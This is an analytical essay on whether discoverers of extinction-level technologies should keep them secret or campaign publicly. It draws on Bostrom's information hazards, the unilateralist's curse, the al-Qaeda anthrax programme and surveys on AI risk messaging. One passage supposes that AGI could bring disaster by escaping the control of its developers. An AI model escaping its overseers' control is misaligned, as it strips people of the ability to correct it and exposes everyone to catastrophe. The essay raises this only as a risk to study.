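# Secrecy or public warning: how to handle knowledge of extinction-level technologies

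## What a discoverer of a dangerous technology can do with the knowledge

A scientist may realise that a line of research could lead to a technology able to kill everyone, and see no sign that anyone else has noticed. The scientist then has to decide whom to tell, if anyone. Keeping quiet may leave the world unprepared, but speaking may give the idea to someone who would use it. Physicists faced a version of this choice in the 1930s, and biologists face it now over engineered germs. It would arise again for anyone who found a workable design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

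The physicist Leo Szilard is the usual example. On 12 September 1933 he read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which reactors and bombs both depend. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom retells the story but supposes that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a few household objects, whereas a real bomb needs kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. In this version, Szilard wants colleagues to stop publishing work that could lead to the discovery. Few of them will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the idea. Bostrom thinks Szilard would eventually fail either way, because the general advance of physics would put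 the discovery within reach of any inventive student.

Researchers define an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, objects to the second half of this definition, arguing that defining the term by lost value ties it to one group's idea of what is valuable. The term "extinction-level technology" is narrower and covers only technologies whose use or accidental release could kill everyone. Security by secrecy means trying to prevent a catastrophe by stopping the spread of the knowledge that would make it possible. An awareness campaign is a deliberate effort to make a wide public know and care about a risk.

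### Why one secret might matter so much

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far they have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone abhors, no mechanism reliably solves the gravest problems between states, and a few people among billions with ordinary motives would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, calls the sharpest form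 of this danger a "recipe for ruin". *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines this as a set of cheap, simple instructions that one person or a small group, with ordinary schooling and means, could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity, though nobody knows of one today.

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His threshold for "devastation" is well below extinction (15 per cent of the world's population dead, or world output down by more than half for over a decade), so the hypothesis could hold even if no technology could cause extinction. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, responds to the objection that if catastrophe were that easy, it would already have happened by chance. He argues that chance events produce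 only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand what they are looking for can search in the right place. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that consumed everything in its path.

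The planet shows that such a danger could go unsuspected for a long time, but not how likely one is on Earth. As an alternative to Bostrom's view, Nielsen offers a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He does expect someone to discover recipes for ruin one day if present institutions persist, but he gives no detailed argument and attributes much of the disagreement to intuitions that people absorb with their training. The general question matters little to the discoverer, since a single recipe is enough to pose the danger. Nielsen also notes briefly that whether a recipe is ruinous depends on what else exists when it appears, such as immunity to a germ or a working missile shield, and this matters more to the discoverer. If he is right, keeping a recipe secret for only some years could still be worthwhile, provided that somebody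 uses the time to build the defence.

### How true information does harm

The standard vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2009), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Of the many kinds it lists, three matter most for dangerous technology, and a bakery can illustrate them. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon, and would arise if a rival got the exact recipe for the bakery's best loaf. An idea hazard would arise if the rival learned only that the loaf stays fresh for two weeks without preservatives, which he had thought impossible, because he would then know that such a recipe exists and is worth looking for. An attention hazard would arise if the recipe were already in a library cookbook among eight hundred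 others and a magazine column singled it out, which would help the rival without revealing anything new.

Attention hazards are easy to overlook because people tend to assume that discussing public facts is harmless. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of methods to consider, and public discussion of society's worst weaknesses helps them narrow the search. Trying to conceal an idea can also help, since an adversary who notices the effort may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom recalls that Peter Wright's rather dull memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

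This catalogue of harms falls well short of a case for secrecy. Bostrom declines to weigh the harms against the benefits of knowledge, and he thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is no response. *What are information hazards*, an explanatory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against calling all biological research an information hazard. It suggests calling something a "potential" information hazard when there is no specific reason to expect harm.

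### What there is to hide

A discoverer who chooses secrecy must still decide what to hide. She can hide that a risk exists, admit the risk but hide how the harm would occur, or hide how far a project has progressed. For example, a laboratory can warn publicly that AGI might be dangerous while keeping its designs and rate of progress secret.

The existence of a risk and the means of harm are the hardest to separate. Nielsen points out that Szilard and Albert Einstein brought President Roosevelt detailed claims about which materials would work and why, not just an intuition. In one of what Nielsen calls his "persuasion paradoxes", the most direct way to make a strong case for an existential risk is to describe a concrete path to extinction, but most people sensibly hesitate to work out such a path or share it. Sceptics then understandably complain that nobody has shown them anything. Whether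 withholding details helps depends on how much a builder would need beyond the basic idea. For real nuclear weapons this was a great deal, and a warning could leave most of it out. In Bostrom's version, where the weapons can be made from household objects, a capable listener could work out the rest, so hiding only the details would achieve very little.

When progress is secret, fear can drive people to race against a rival who is barely competing. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because they believed that Hitler might get the bomb first. Bostrom judges the fear reasonable at the time, though it turned out to be unfounded. Richard Feynman, who worked on the project, later thought that he had failed morally by not reconsidering once it was clear that Germany had no bomb and would lose without one. Openness is also risky,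 because anyone who sees a successful demonstration learns that the technology is possible.

### Malice and accident

The effect of secrecy also depends on who would cause the disaster. A warning will not deter people who want to kill everyone, but a lack of means holds them back. Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman, in a paper on whether terrorism could threaten humanity's survival, note that several terrorist groups and other violent actors have shown an interest in doing existential harm, but that their capability has fallen far short of their ambition. Published science can narrow that gap. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the Meselson Center at the research institute RAND, cites al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who began an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical literature. The planned attack never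 happened. The case supports keeping some methods unpublished, although a failed programme is weak evidence of how much the reading helped.

Partial secrecy does little to reduce the risk from the very easiest technologies. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would cut that risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance whether it would take one such person or thousands to cause a catastrophe. The same reasoning seems to apply to halving the number of people who know the method.

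Accidents differ from deliberate misuse because the people who might cause them want to avoid them. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. If Teller had kept his worry to himself, the first nuclear test, in 1945, might have gone ahead without anyone checking. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo test predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one component would contribute nothing. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that this calculation was the one that failed, rather than the one about the atmosphere. Well-meaning developers have no reason to look for a risk that has been hidden from them, and keeping the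 method secret also excludes outsiders who might have caught a mistake.

A warning does not always stop developers. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study. The project's leaders would surely have liked everyone to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler would not, and might have gone ahead despite knowing the risk. AGI could also lead to disaster either accidentally, by escaping the control of developers who meant well, or through deliberate use. Nielsen stresses that a far more capable system that obeyed its user perfectly would be just as alarming in the hands of a doomsday cult.

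### The options, from silence to campaign

Arranged roughly from the most closed to the most open, the discoverer's options are these:

1. Stop the work and say nothing. This can be reversed: the work can restart and the discoverer can speak later, at least until somebody else finds the same thing.
2. Tell a few experts. Szilard approached the physicists most likely to hit on the idea themselves. They can promise silence, but they cannot unlearn what they heard.
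3. Tell a government. Szilard and Einstein did this too, and the government they warned built the bomb. A member of RAND's expert panel observed that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even on a "need-to-know" basis.
4. Publish with details withheld. This is reversible in one direction only, since the missing details can follow later and the published part cannot come back.
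5. Publish in full. Nothing about this can be undone.
6. Campaign. The organisers can stop, but whatever the public has learned stays learned, and so does whatever a hostile listener picked up.

The order is not strict. A campaign that names a danger without describing methods may reveal less to someone trying to build the technology than a full technical paper read by fifty people, but create a far larger attention hazard.

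Software security has long experience with the fourth option. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, a guide to reporting software flaws, describes a limited disclosure that tells users enough to protect themselves but withholds the code that would show an attacker how to exploit the flaw. This is meant to slow attackers until a fix is ready, so the approach applies to extinction-level technology only where something like a fix is on the way.

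Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that researchers should judge how hazardous a result might be before anyone does the experiment, and then disclose it in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. RAND's framework, written for biosecurity research and for emerging worries such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), provides a procedure for this. Research teams fill in a first form while drafting the proposal and a longer one after the work begins, then repeat both before publication. Scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and consequence place the project on a grid, and the result can be unrestricted publication, publication without methods or sensitive data, or a halt to the work.

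The grid is least reliable for extinction risks. Its designers warn that it can put a 0.01 per cent chance and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in the same box, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold, and they recommend direct calculation for unlikely but grave events. Specialists also disagree about how open to be. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection of biosecurity experts' views published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, one contributor urges more open discussion of threats to reduce them, and another would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary.

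When in doubt, a discoverer has an obvious reason to start near the top of the list, because they can still disclose later but cannot take a disclosure back. But waiting may leave too little time to prepare. Bostrom points out that international agreements can take decades to negotiate, while protection may be needed soon after a danger becomes clear to everyone. He adds that it might even be needed before then, if nobody can safely explain the danger in public.

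## The case for keeping a new extinction risk quiet

The case for silence starts from the premise that anyone who wants to kill everyone faces what Bostrom calls a "vast search task", which a warning can shorten. Suppose that a group can think of 1,000 methods, only one of which would work, and has the money to pursue ten. If it picks at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of including the right one. A warning that narrows the field to 20 methods, including the right one, raises that chance to 50 per cent, even if it contains no instructions.

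Bostrom gives the example of a public debate that concentrates on viral attacks. An adversary who follows it may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemical weapons. The argument that public attention can guide attackers is most persuasive for a danger that nobody else has noticed, because an attacker would otherwise have to find it himself.

### One success is enough

The second premise concerns how many people could cause extinction. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) quote the astronomer Martin Rees on a world with "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine", where one person's irrational act, or even mistake, could kill everybody.

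If N people know of a method and could carry it out, and each independently has a chance p of doing so in a given year, the chance that they all refrain is (1−p)^N, so the yearly risk is 1−(1−p)^N. When p is one in 100,000, each person is almost certainly harmless, but the yearly risk is about 1 per cent with 1,000 such people and about 9.5 per cent with 10,000. Over ten years, those risks grow to roughly 10 per cent and 63 per cent.

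Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a model of this kind to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once biotechnology gives many individuals the power to end it. The median survival time is about 0.7 divided by the product of N and p. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he supposes that 180,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, which gives a median of 3.8 years. He then considers the objection that an attacker would need a great deal of money as well as knowledge. If an attack cost $1 billion, 2,755 people and families could afford it, and the median would rise to 251 years. He counts 228 who could afford $10 billion and about two dozen who could afford $50 billion. The same formula gives medians of roughly 3,000 and 29,000 years for these groups.

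Nobody has measured p, so these lifespans are illustrations, not forecasts. The formula is more useful for showing when silence matters. If p is one in 100,000, a warning that raises N from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 8.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. If 100,000 people already have the knowledge and the means, the risk is already 63 per cent a year, and another 9,000 people add only about three points. The premise therefore supports silence much more strongly when few people have the knowledge than when most specialists do.

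The formula also assumes that the actors are independent, but their chances of success all depend on whether the method works at all. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it fails for everyone, and a 10 per cent chance that it works and each person has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of using it. The average p is still one in 100,000. But with 10,000 people, the risk is 6.3 per cent in the first year, instead of the 9.5 per cent the formula gives, and 10 per cent over ten years, instead of 63, because further attempts add no risk if the method cannot work.

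Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, expects little from halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives, because it is so uncertain how likely any one person is to attack. If the chance that a person with the knowledge would use it to attack could be anything from one in a thousand to one in a billion, halving the number of people who have it matters much only when the expected number of attacks happens to be close to one. To make a large difference, secrecy has to keep that group hundreds or thousands of times smaller than it would otherwise be. That is conceivable when only five people know about a discovery, but hardly so once it has been in the journals for a decade.

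### Waiting keeps the choice open

The third premise is that discoverers can end their silence later but cannot undo publication. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis, who thinks that for this reason discoverers should be extra cautious whenever they are unsure.

Suppose a researcher sees a 70 per cent chance that publishing would do 10 units of good and a 30 per cent chance that it would do 20 units of harm. Publishing now would do 1 unit of net good on average (7 minus 6), so it is better than never publishing. But if a year of quiet study would reveal which case she is in, she could wait and publish only in the good case. That would do 7 units of good on average, less whatever benefit is lost to the delay, so waiting is better unless the delay destroys more than 6 of those 7 units.

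This depends on her learning something during the year, and someone who tells nobody may have no way to find out whether publication would help. The option can also expire if somebody else makes the same discovery, or if the world comes to depend on the thing she could have warned about. An early warning about memory errors in the programming language C would have been easy to act on in the 1970s, before an enormous body of software relied on the language. Lewis accepts that getting ahead of a more reckless publisher has some value, but only in the rare case where the discoverer knows that disclosure is imminent, rather than merely thinking it possible.

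The physicist Joseph Rotblat's experience shows both the value and the limits of staying silent while keeping the option to speak later. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how he noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes, so an immensely powerful explosion might be possible. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Silence had let him wait for better information, but the information that changed his mind was misleading, and he could not take back what he had told his colleagues.

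### The unilateralist's curse

Rotblat assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and he was right. When several people hold the same secret, any one of them can reveal it, so the decision falls to whoever most favours publishing, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five people have made a discovery whose publication would do net harm, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication to be good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them publishes, even though all five mean well.

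Bostrom and colleagues model each agent's estimate of an act's value as the true value plus an independent random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single agent has about a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the act for a good one. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. Nobody has to be selfish or biased for this to happen. The estimates may be right on average, but the act goes ahead if any one of them is positive. The problem is worse when the act cannot be undone. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced them and had not, and Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

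Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position act alone less often, by enough to offset the group's tendency to act too often. They could do this by sharing and discussing their evidence, but with dangerous knowledge this may be impossible, since telling the others can be the very act in dispute. Alternatively, each person could discount their own judgment, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below their estimate because winning suggests that the estimate was too high. Each person would estimate the value of publishing as if they were the most optimistic member of the group. In the simplest version of the model, where true values and errors have the same spread, a person should act only if the benefit looks larger than 0.54 standard deviations when there are two agents, or 1 standard deviation when there are four.

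The last remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide what to do. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines. A binding majority vote would also work. If five discoverers each have a 10 per cent chance of erring, and their errors are independent, at least three of them will err less than 1 per cent of the time. But five people with the same training may share a blind spot, which would make the vote less reliable. A discoverer who cannot safely contact the others can imagine the vote and abide by the result she expects.

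Requiring unanimous agreement before publishing would be a poor rule. If publication would do good and each of the five people has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the rule would block it 41 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the unilateralist's curse, in which one person's mistake prevents a beneficial publication instead of causing a harmful one.

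*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, disputes the whole approach. It argues that peer pressure, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already make people too deferential, and that a general principle of conformity would suppress actions the world needs. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. The worry applies to warnings because a lone specialist who sees a danger her colleagues deny would lose the imagined vote and keep quiet.

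Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks were behind much of what people now regard as progress, and that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to the documents. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and that an imagined vote could include outsiders. They also suggest that the curse may once have usefully offset excessive deference, but that such deference is weaker in modern science, where prizes go to whoever is first.

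The historical cases are poor evidence about revealing a means of extinction. Neither Ellsberg nor Semmelweis gave anyone a way to kill. Another of the essay's examples, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, judged a missile alarm to be false in 1983 and did good by not passing the warning on. According to the essay itself, sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, though altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor there. The cases are, however, evidence against applying the principle to every warning, including one that names no method.

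Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, under-regulated fields and new technologies, and a newly discovered extinction-level technology would probably fit all three. He points to experiments on influenza viruses, in which the researchers responded to criticism with internal reviews and reviews by like-minded colleagues. Those checks were designed for ordinary research, and there was no reason to expect them to work for a small chance of an enormous disaster.

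### Who would use the knowledge

This matters only if someone would use the method. Kallenborn and Ackerman think at least a handful of the world's roughly 8 billion people will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. A group would find this much easier to do than a lone individual would, but its members would generally all need to share the motive. If an attack takes a team of ten, 10,000 people with the right knowledge can form at most 1,000 separate teams, and very few of those teams would have ten members who all agreed to the attack.

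Some ideologies could unite such a team. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader believed he had to bring on the apocalypse, sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands. On the fringes of radical environmentalism, a 1989 notice in *Earth First! Journal* asked for research on a virus that would eliminate only humans. Strong negative utilitarianism, which puts minimising suffering above all else, could also imply that human life should end, though Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it.

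Even these groups rarely aim for literal extinction. Aum's leader expected to emerge from the final war as a new Christ. A group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so a method that left the planet uninhabitable would not have served its purpose.

Even fewer people have the means to cause extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm to be "extremely low" in the near to medium term. They think biological weapons are the only current ones plausibly within reach of terrorists working on their own, and experts disagree about whether those could ever kill everyone. With present technology, N may be zero. This does not defeat the case for silence, because the discoverer fears a technology that would remove the need for rare skills. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a trend toward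 this in biology, where winning student teams in an annual competition now do work that only advanced laboratories could do several years earlier. A publication that is harmless today will still be available when more people can use it.

A highly capable attacker might not need a public warning to learn of a new risk. Government weapons programmes employ specialists, and Nonlinear's summary of the literature includes the argument that an idea an outsider thought of in one day is probably obvious to experts. Florian Dorner, in a comment on the summary, suggests another possibility, that the experts noticed the idea and agreed to say nothing. Lewis adds that the typical terrorist is not a mastermind and might pick up an idea he would never have had himself.

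So a warning only makes people more dangerous if they can carry out a method but are not inventive enough to think of it. There would be many such people if thinking of the method is harder than carrying it out, and almost none if carrying it out is harder, as with real nuclear weapons. The search argument seems to depend on which is harder, and this has to be settled separately for each technology. Nonlinear's summary recommends asking about "counterfactual rarity", meaning how many other people already have the information or soon will.

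Besides secrecy, limiting totalitarianism might reduce the danger from such people. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating would-be destroyers as a fixed population and proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create a significant share of them. This is only a hypothesis, since his main illustration is a character in a Liu Cixin novel who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, though, a state that enforced secrecy through heavy surveillance could radicalise more people.

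### Whether to look at all

If a dangerous discovery is this hard to handle, it may be better not to make it. Bostrom concedes that thinking about existential risk could do more harm than good, because anyone who gets a good idea will be tempted to share it, though he would like to believe the work helps on balance. As a military parallel, he suggests that the United States might do well not to push ahead with electromagnetic pulse weapons, because it depends so heavily on electronics that they would help its adversaries more.

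According to Nonlinear, the biologist Kevin Esvelt advises against trying to come up with new threats of the most serious kind or thinking about how they could be carried out. Dorner thinks this is a good rule for most people, but worries about "massive blindspots" if only those trying to increase the risk thought about such threats.

Ćirković wants researchers to search systematically for threatening technologies before they appear, because he thinks it makes little sense to wait for one and only then regulate it. In terms of Bostrom's urn of inventions, they would look inside, find the black balls and leave them there. They would draw a "metatechnological map", similar to the technology trees in strategy games, which show what a player must invent before something else becomes possible. The map would show how existing and foreseeable technologies depend on one another, and researchers would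 assess the risks of each branch and perhaps close off the worst ones. He compares the map to a good mechanic's mental picture of a car, which covers what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail, without describing every part. As possible methods he mentions expert surveys, patent analysis and computer models.

An obvious objection is that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map, especially since the worst surprises may have little connection to present knowledge. Ćirković replies by listing claims of impossibility that proved wrong, such as Auguste Comte's assertion that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. He admits this does not show that the problem can be solved. The methods he cites come from forecasting in fields like aerospace, which is very different from finding weapons that nobody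 has imagined.

The search argument implies that the map would itself be a hazard, an objection he does not answer. A working map would show an attacker where to look, as a warning does, but for every dangerous technology at once. A coarse map that marked whole fields as risky would reveal less, but it would still guide an attacker's search. Restricting access brings back the unilateralist's curse. If 50 people could read the map and each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to make it public, the chance that at least one would release it is roughly 40 per cent.

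A partial solution is to put the hazards in a screening system that works without anyone having to read the list. Nonlinear describes a proposal by SecureDNA, a project to screen orders for synthetic DNA, under which only the discoverer of a hazard and perhaps a couple of other experts would know that it was considered one. This could work where an attacker must go through a checkpoint such as a DNA supplier, but not for a method that needs only household materials.

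## Whether awareness campaigns do more harm than good

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no technical information, but the press covered it widely. Any harm from awareness campaigns, unlike harm from scientific disclosure, therefore comes mainly from who starts paying attention and how those people react.

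Critics of awareness campaigns fear that attackers may take up the idea, engineers and investors may want to build the technology, governments may race each other to develop it, and the public may stop listening to warnings or neglect other problems.

### Inspiring attackers

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote to the group's military chief about chemical and biological weapons. "We only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", he wrote, by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul and quoted it in *The Atlantic* in 2004. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program*, Zawahiri and the military chief started a weapons programme in May 1999, two years before the date in RAND's framework.

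Al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, the American defence secretary. Cohen held up a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. This revealed no secret, since al-Zawahiri noted that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War. If Cohen's warning did prompt the programme, it is an almost pure example of an attention hazard.

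Others trace al-Qaeda's interest to different causes. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated it to Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in 1995. Harmouch (2026) describes a longstanding ambition among al-Qaeda's leaders, who regarded acquiring such weapons as an obligation. Bin Laden had called it a religious duty in 1998, the year before the memo. These accounts are compatible if al-Qaeda already wanted some weapon of mass destruction and American warnings led it to consider biological ones. In that case, the warnings shortened al-Qaeda's search for a weapon but did not create its intent to attack.

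The programme achieved very little. It had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the microbiologist whom al-Zawahiri recruited failed to obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000, and his successor had to abandon the laboratory after the American-led invasion in October 2001. Attention to these weapons had led the group to pursue them without giving it the skill to make them. This is not very reassuring if a new technology requires hardly any skill, which is the discoverer's main fear.

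The memo also suggests that campaigns should avoid saying that weapons are easy to make, since al-Zawahiri singled out the enemy's worry about this. A campaign can usually describe a danger without saying it. Warnings about AGI carry less of this risk, because only organisations with enormous computing resources can currently try to build it.

Researchers can measure copycat crimes more easily than the effect of warnings. In 1982 an unknown poisoner killed seven people in the Chicago area by putting cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. Time's *Copycats Are on the Prowl* reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had counted 270 suspected tamperings in the following month but judged only 36 to be real. Time's *Tylenol Tragedies* (2009) presents all 270 as actual tamperings. According to the encyclopedia entry *Product Tampering*, many of the attacks that followed the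 publicity were fake or staged, often by people who wanted attention. One benefit was that the FDA went on to require tamper-proof seals on over-the-counter drugs.

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, estimated how often mass killings are imitated, using the dates of 232 in the United States between 2006 and 2013, each with at least four victims. In their model, killings occur at a background rate, and each one raises the chance of another by an amount that fades exponentially. They estimated that each mass killing led to 0.28 more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.56, and that the effect lasted about 13 days on average. On that estimate, imitation accounts for a little over a quarter of mass killings. Each school shooting led to an estimated 0.22 more. They found no significant effect for shootings with three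 or fewer deaths, possibly because these are too common to cause a sensation.

In 2017 Lankford and Tomek found no significant contagion in the same data. Their main test counted the killings that came within 14 days of the previous one. Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that this test could hardly have detected the effect. Contagion should raise the share of killings inside the window only from about 69 per cent to about 71 per cent, because a surplus in the first few days is followed by a shortfall. The reply seems right about the test, though the size of the effect remains very uncertain. Suicide shows a similar pattern. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* estimates that after the actor Robin Williams died in 2014, the rate of contagion among people already considering suicide roughly tripled.

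None of these figures applies well to extinction risks. The imitators copied something that had just happened, usually with things they already owned or could buy in a shop. Nobody has ever caused human extinction, so a warning about it offers no successful example to copy, and an impulse that fades within two weeks would not sustain a project lasting years. Al-Qaeda is the closer comparison, because it planned for a long time and responded to a warning, but it is a single case and the project failed. The evidence therefore suggests that warnings carry some risk of inspiring attackers, but it doesn't show how large that risk is. Even a small risk matters if one success would kill everyone.

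### Recruiting builders

Ambitious people who hear that a technology could end the world also learn that it may be possible and extremely powerful. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AGI for most of his career, had done more to accelerate it than anyone else. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in it, helping the AI company DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

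The history gives the claim some support. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky had helped establish. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, had warned publicly about AI and wanted a counterweight to Google, which by then owned DeepMind. But Altman was talking about a critic of his company, and may have been teasing him. He also gave no estimate of how much later AGI research would have taken off without Yudkowsky.

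Some critics think that extinction warnings still help AI companies. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report that researchers concerned with AI's present harms say such warnings help these companies recruit staff. They also list whether companies benefit from the warnings as a point of disagreement. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that warnings caused the recent surge of investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development then made people worry. That is plausible for the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it cannot explain why investors backed DeepMind more than a decade earlier.

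Without the warnings, somebody would probably still have tried to build AGI. DeepMind's founders already had that ambition when they sought funding, and might have found the money elsewhere. Much of the progress that made their plans credible came from faster chips and university research on neural networks, and fear of extinction did little to motivate either. The warnings may have brought AGI closer by some years, but they seem unlikely to determine whether it is built at all.

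Even a few years' delay in AGI could be valuable, so any time lost because of the warnings has to be weighed against their other effects. Suppose that without the warnings, AGI would arrive in year 30 and safety research would begin in year 25, leaving five years to prepare. With them, AGI arrives in year 25 but the research begins in year 10, leaving fifteen. The world has lost five years before AGI but gained ten years of preparation. The warnings do more good than harm in this case if early safety research is useful, but not if researchers can learn little until they have advanced systems to study. Nobody knows the real numbers, and people who agree about the history can still disagree about whether the warnings helped overall.

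The warnings Altman described were also quite unlike a mass campaign, because they circulated at conferences, on blogs and in private conversations among people who had the money or skill to act. A typical member of the public who hears about AGI on the radio can't start a company like DeepMind. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against exciting a small circle of technologists than against informing the public. Warnings should also attract fewer new builders over time, because very few potential builders will be unaware of a technology once the world's largest companies are trying to build it.

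### Denial, fatigue and distraction

A campaign can also fail by making people turn away. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about extinction risks, tested whether news articles and videos about AI changed people's minds. It ran ten online surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands, asking the same questions before and after each person read or watched one item. On average, 40 per cent of participants moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it, ranging from 26 to 64 per cent depending on the item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

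People did not, on the whole, respond with denial. But the study had no control group, and participants who answer the same question before and after watching a video about AI can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. It also did not check whether the change lasted. A rise of nearly seven points within one sitting is weak evidence of what people will believe a year later, and even weaker evidence of what they will do.

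In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least persuasive of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst overall. Extinction ranked highest among 18- to 24-year-olds, who put it fourth out of six.

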